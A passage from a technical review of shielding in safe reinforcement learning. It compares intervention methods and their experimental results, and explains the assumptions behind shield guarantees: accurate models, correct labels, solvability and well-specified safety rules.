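Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much more careful test, comparing three mechanisms on the same sets of safe states: replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one, projecting it onto the nearest safe one, and masking, which lets the agent choose only safe actions. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each to balance a pendulum and to stabilize a simulated quadrotor. All three mechanisms prevented every violation, while the unprotected learners still committed some after training converged. On the quadrotor, the harder task, replacement gave the highest average reward and intervened least.

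Krasowski and colleagues also compared ways of recording the reward when an action is replaced. Recording it under the proposed action with an added penalty worked best. Recording it under the executed action, which is how they classify the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, made replacement perform worse. The harm was most visible with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that assumes its data come from its current policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty where possible, and recording the reward under the executed action only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's actions.

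The penalty helped here, although it had hurt in the 15-by-9 grid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for continuous actions, such as a motor's thrust. Projection sends many unsafe actions to the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward and the agent can't tell how unsafe its choice was. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores this information, but there is little to restore when the agent chooses among four moves in a grid.

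Advice still varies on whether to credit the action the learner proposed or the one the shield executed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the action that the shield chose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also says that the critic, the part of a learner that estimates values, should learn from the executed action. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such a critic estimates the value of the filtered policy, whereas a critic that sees only the proposed actions generally does not describe what those actions do in the unfiltered environment. Krasowski and colleagues agree with crediting the executed action if the algorithm can learn from actions it did not choose, but their experiments with PPO favor crediting the proposed action.

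Later tests did not reproduce replacement's lead over masking. Krasowski and colleagues had devised their own mask for continuous actions, which worked only when the safe actions formed a box with the same centre as the full range. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) tested three more flexible masks with PPO. In a navigation task where about 70% of the action space was safe on average, replacement beat plain PPO but did significantly worse than all three masks. On a two-dimensional quadrotor, replacement and two of the masks shared the highest reward. Masking seems to be the better choice when the safe set is not too small, and replacement's earlier lead was probably due in part to the limits of the earlier mask.

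The best-documented test of a shield with absolute guarantees in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a preemptive shield and a masked version of PPO. A drone delivers packages while a second drone, which the shield's model treats as an attacker, may try to collide with it. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent never violated safety and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, though the unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward. The speed-up is unsurprising because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer grid worlds. Shielded agents reached a high reward early, while an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but violated the safety rule throughout training.

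Shields can also slow learning, according to the same review. Visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and a restrictive shield may keep it from discovering the best policy. In the review's example of a package drone flying in wind, a shield that tolerated no risk within its 20-step horizon sent the drone the long way around a building. The drone ended with a lower reward than it did under shields that tolerated a small risk.

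Adding a shield only after training can reduce performance too, although the preprint lists this option as a big advantage of post-posed shields. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment may cause oscillation at the edge of the safe region, as the agent pushes outward and the shield pushes back. In *FAITH* (2026), which uses a learned safety filter, the return fell when PPO trained without the filter in the loop, because the policy did not adapt to the filter's corrections.

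## What must be true for the guarantee to hold

The shield's guarantee holds for any learner, but it requires an accurate model of the environment, correct labels, a starting state from which safety is possible, a game small enough to solve, and rules that describe the actual harm. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields only in simulators, where these conditions are much easier to meet than in the physical world.

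### The abstraction must allow everything that can happen

Suppose the hot-water tank leaks and can lose 2 litres a second with the valve closed, but the abstraction allows the level to fall by at most 1 litre a second. The first time the level drops from 50 litres to 48, the game enters the paradise state permanently, and the shield stops blocking anything, even if the tank is about to run dry. A single wrong gauge reading could have the same effect.

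Alshiekh and colleagues note that an event the abstraction rules out shows that the abstraction is wrong. Designers could use such an event as an alarm that shuts the system down or starts a backup controller, though the paper includes no such step. The alarm could come too late. For example, if the leaking tank holds 2 litres, the drop that contradicts the abstraction also empties it.

The experiments provide little evidence about how shields cope with wrong models, since both grid worlds in the preprint used exact ones. The car's shield used a much coarser description, which indicated only on which side a wall was less than 60 pixels away. The car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by at most 7.5 degrees, so it needs less than 25 pixels to turn parallel to a wall straight ahead. A coarse model can be enough when the margin is this wide, but choosing the margin requires knowing the car's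 speed and turning circle. In the preprint, Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable if the set of safe actions depends on the state.

Waga and colleagues learn the model during training instead. They record the learner's actions and their outcomes as a branching tree, then merge states of the tree that seem to behave alike. They compute a shield from the resulting small automaton and update both as training continues. Merging allows the shield to block an action that the learner has never tried in a given state, if the action led to a violation in a similar one. The standard algorithm merges two states unless it finds a difference in the data, which would block many safe actions early in training. Waga and colleagues therefore merge only states that share a long enough sequence of matching steps. The shield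 treats actions without data as safe, because otherwise the learner could not explore.

This learned shield reduced the number of bad episodes compared with unshielded learning on all seven tasks tested, with 30 runs each. In a car-racing game, episodes in which the car spun off the road fell by about 77%. In a grid world with a second robot, bad episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the final controllers performed worse than those trained without a shield. A learned shield can't prevent accidents of a kind it has no data on. Its guarantee holds only in the limit, once the learner has explored all the actions the shield allows. The method also assumes that nothing is random once the actions of the controller and the environment are fixed.

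Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start with a cautious model and loosen it as measurements come in. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. When the controller commands an acceleration $u$, the train's real acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The shield knows only a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ and an upper bound $\bar{\varphi}$. If $B$ is the strongest braking command, a train at speed $v$ is certain to stop within

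$$\frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi})}.$$

If $v$ is 20 metres per second, $B$ is 1 metre per second squared, $\underline{\theta}$ is 0.5 and $\bar{\varphi}$ is 0.1, the train has to start braking 500 metres ahead. If measurements raise $\underline{\theta}$ to 0.9, the distance falls to 250 metres. The designers use a theorem prover to show in advance that the controller is safe for all values within the bounds, so the shield needs no new proof when the bounds change.

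Because the measurements are noisy, each update of the bounds has a small chance of being wrong. The designers fix a total failure probability in advance, and each update uses up part of it. Once the total is used up, the bounds stop changing. Feng and colleagues prove that the system then remains safe forever with probability at least 1 minus this total. In their tests, no shielded agent crashed during or after training. The table compares agents with no shield, with the adaptive shield, and with the same shield with fixed bounds.

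| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Return: no shield | Return: adaptive shield | Return: fixed bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and little noise | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes and much noise | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
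| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Adapting the bounds recovered much of the reward lost with a permanently cautious shield. The real system must still follow the equations for some fixed values of the unknowns, $\theta$. Brakes that wear out during the journey would violate this assumption by changing $\theta$.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle errors in estimated probabilities. They aim to keep the probability of a violation below a chosen limit, which is weaker than ruling violations out. They sample each action many times in a simulator and compute an interval for the probability of each outcome. If 100 samples contain no collision, for example, the observed collision rate is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to about 3.6%. They design the shield for the worst probabilities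 within the intervals. They prove that it keeps the true risk below the limit whenever all the intervals contain the true values, and they choose the intervals so that this happens with 95% confidence.

On two versions of each of three tasks, this shield met the limit wherever it could be built. A shield based on single estimates often failed to meet it when samples were few. With small samples, however, the more cautious shield lowered rewards, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were too wide for any shield to exist. The tests were small, with three random seeds and 15 evaluation episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments. The proof assumes that the simulator matches reality in everything relevant to safety. Since no number of samples can show that an outcome is impossible, the designers must also know either which outcomes can occur or how rare the rarest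 one can be.

### The labels must be correct

In Seaquest, the learner received only screen images, but the shield read its inputs from the simulator's internal state. A real submarine would have to measure its depth and oxygen with instruments that can fail.

A wrong label can be harder to detect than a wrong abstraction. Suppose the gauge on the water tank always reads 1 litre too high. When the tank holds 3 litres, the gauge shows 4, so the shield allows the valve to close. Over the next three seconds the tank may run dry while the gauge falls from 4 to 1. All these readings agree with the abstraction, so the shield can't detect the problem from its data. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that a shield can keep a system out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

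Designers who know how their sensors can fail can include this in the model, usually by making it a partially observable MDP, in which the true state is hidden and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. A cautious shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the observations. For example, if a gauge may be off by 1 litre in either direction, the shield might allow the valve to close only at a reading of 5 or more, rather than the 4 or more it would allow with a perfect gauge.

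Computing policies for such models is hard, and some versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. But a shield doesn't have to find every safe action. The 2025 review cites Carr and colleagues (2023) for the finding that cautious shields are feasible in non-trivial examples under partial observability. These shields guarantee safety and can speed up learning, but they still depend on a correct model of what the agent may observe in each state.

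The probabilistic logic shields of Yang and colleagues accept uncertain labels directly, such as a neural network's estimate that there is an 80% chance a pedestrian is ahead. How accurately the shield rates an action's safety then depends on how accurate these estimates are.

### Safety must be possible in the worst case

No shield exists if the starting state lies outside the winning region, which can easily happen when the model includes unlikely dangers. In the review's drone example, a cell near a building is dangerous if the wind could blow the drone into the building whichever way it tries to fly. A drone that starts in a narrow street may therefore have no safe strategy, however rare such gusts are.

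A probabilistic shield accepts a small risk. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state within $h$ steps from state $s$, if the agent acts as safely as possible. This is 1 if $s$ is itself bad. Otherwise $x_0(s)=0$ and

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_{h-1}(s').$$

The shield allows an action if this formula's sum for that action is at most a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. The number of steps must be finite because small risks add up. A 0.1% risk per step, for example, becomes 63% over 1,000 steps.

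In the review's test with the delivery drone in the wind, the shields used limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer collisions during training. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with a limit of 0 or no shield.

However, the limit does not cap the total risk. In another example from the review, the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and a policy meets this limit if it takes a risky action B at most once. At each step, the shield checks whether the agent could still stay within the limit by acting safely from then on. This is always possible, so the agent may take B every time. If B carried a 10% risk, the total risk of taking it four times would be about 34%. A shield could instead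 track past risks and allow B only once, but the review describes such schemes as conservative and hard to compute. They also restrict an agent for past risks that caused no harm.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no probabilistic shield can always keep the total risk within the limit and also leave every safe policy unchanged. In the example their proof uses, what amounts to a coin flip sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action only in room 1, or only in room 2, meets the limit. If a policy chooses it in both rooms, the agent is certain to die.

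Suppose the agent is in room 1 and chooses the fatal action. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the first policy, which is safe. If it allows the action, it must block the fatal action in room 2 to keep the total within the limit, and this interferes with the second policy, which is also safe. The 2018 shield can have both properties because this conflict disappears when the limit is zero.

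Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it did not take. It never interferes with a safe policy, but the total risk can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the opposite and always keeps the risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a classical shield. A third kind starts out strict and adds choices the agent has tried to make, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It must wait until the end of an episode to add them, because in the coin-flip example a shield that updated immediately would allow the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered. In the experiments, this third shield was both safe and much more permissive, though it may need a large record of past choices.

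The theorem is compatible with the proof by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues that their shield allows every safe policy for their model, because their agent has to declare in advance how it will divide the permitted risk among the possible next states. Before the coin flip, it could assign all the risk to room 1 and none to room 2, or the reverse. This gives the shield the information about the other room that it lacks in the setting of Heck and colleagues. The theorem therefore seems to limit shields that observe only the agent's actions, and an agent that also declares its plans can avoid the conflict.

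Both of these methods use a model to look ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without one. The agent chooses among options, behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection on the left. A neural network learns from experience how likely each option is to finish safely, using a rule that judges one step at a time. The shield then makes the agent less likely to choose options with low estimates.

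Ascari and colleagues tested this on two simulated city maps, with ten random seeds each. On one map, the vehicle repeated its previous move with 30% probability instead of obeying the new command, so braking close to a pedestrian could fail. Compared with a shield that looked only one step ahead, the new shield reduced violations by 98% when the network had been trained beforehand and by 75% when it learned along with the agent. Some violations remained, and the risk has no proven limit. The method also assumes correct rules, noise-free sensors and a ready-made set of options.

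### The model must be small enough to solve

The time needed to solve a game grows only in proportion to the game's size, but that size can grow very quickly. If a robot and a moving obstacle can each be in any cell of a 15-by-9 grid, there are 135 × 135 = 18,225 combinations of positions. Each further obstacle multiplies this number by 135, so with four obstacles there are about 45 billion. Rules that need memory multiply it again. For probabilistic shields, computing time also grows in proportion to the number of steps they look ahead.

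The review reports that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, citing work from 2020, but adds that real applications may need far more. Leaving out details that don't affect safety helps little when safety depends on many moving objects, as in city traffic.

Continuous quantities such as speed and angle cause a similar problem. A finite model has to divide them into bands, and halving the width of the bands for four quantities multiplies the number of states by 16. Feng and colleagues avoid this with a shield that evaluates a formula instead of looking up a state in a table. In their experiments, shielding added at most 15% to the computing time during training, but experts have to do the difficult work of writing the model and proving it safe. Learning the model automatically requires less expertise but more computation. In the driving task, Waga and colleagues'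 learned shield added about two and a half hours to training.

### The rules must describe the harm

Even a perfect shield for the water tank would let the learner boil the water, because no rule forbids it.

When a harm is hard to put into a rule, designers sometimes forbid a warning sign of it instead. In the car-racing game, Waga and colleagues wanted to prevent the car from spinning endlessly off the road, so their shield's rule was that the car must not stay off the road for several steps in a row, which tends to lead to a spin. Such a substitute may block harmless driving and miss other ways the harm can occur. Simple rules can also contain hidden assumptions. Ascari and colleagues' rules treat stopping as safe everywhere, which is reasonable on their maps but would not be on a motorway.

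A safety rule also cannot ensure that the agent ever finishes its task. The review describes a partial remedy, in which the shield keeps the agent out of states from which it could no longer finish. For example, the shield could stop a drone from using so much battery that it can't reach its destination. The drone might still hover until it has just enough battery left, when the shield would have to force it to fly on. If a task has no such limit, finishing depends on the agent. An agent that regularly tries random allowed actions will eventually finish under suitable conditions, but the guarantee then no longer covers every learner. Another approach, which the review attributes to Avni and colleagues (2019), penalizes both violations and interventions and uses these penalties to decide when the shield should step in.

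An ordinary shield can enforce a deadline only if it can meet the deadline whatever the environment does. If the model allows the wind to blow a drone backward at every step, no strategy can guarantee arrival within 30 minutes, so the designers have to accept a probabilistic guarantee or drop the deadline.
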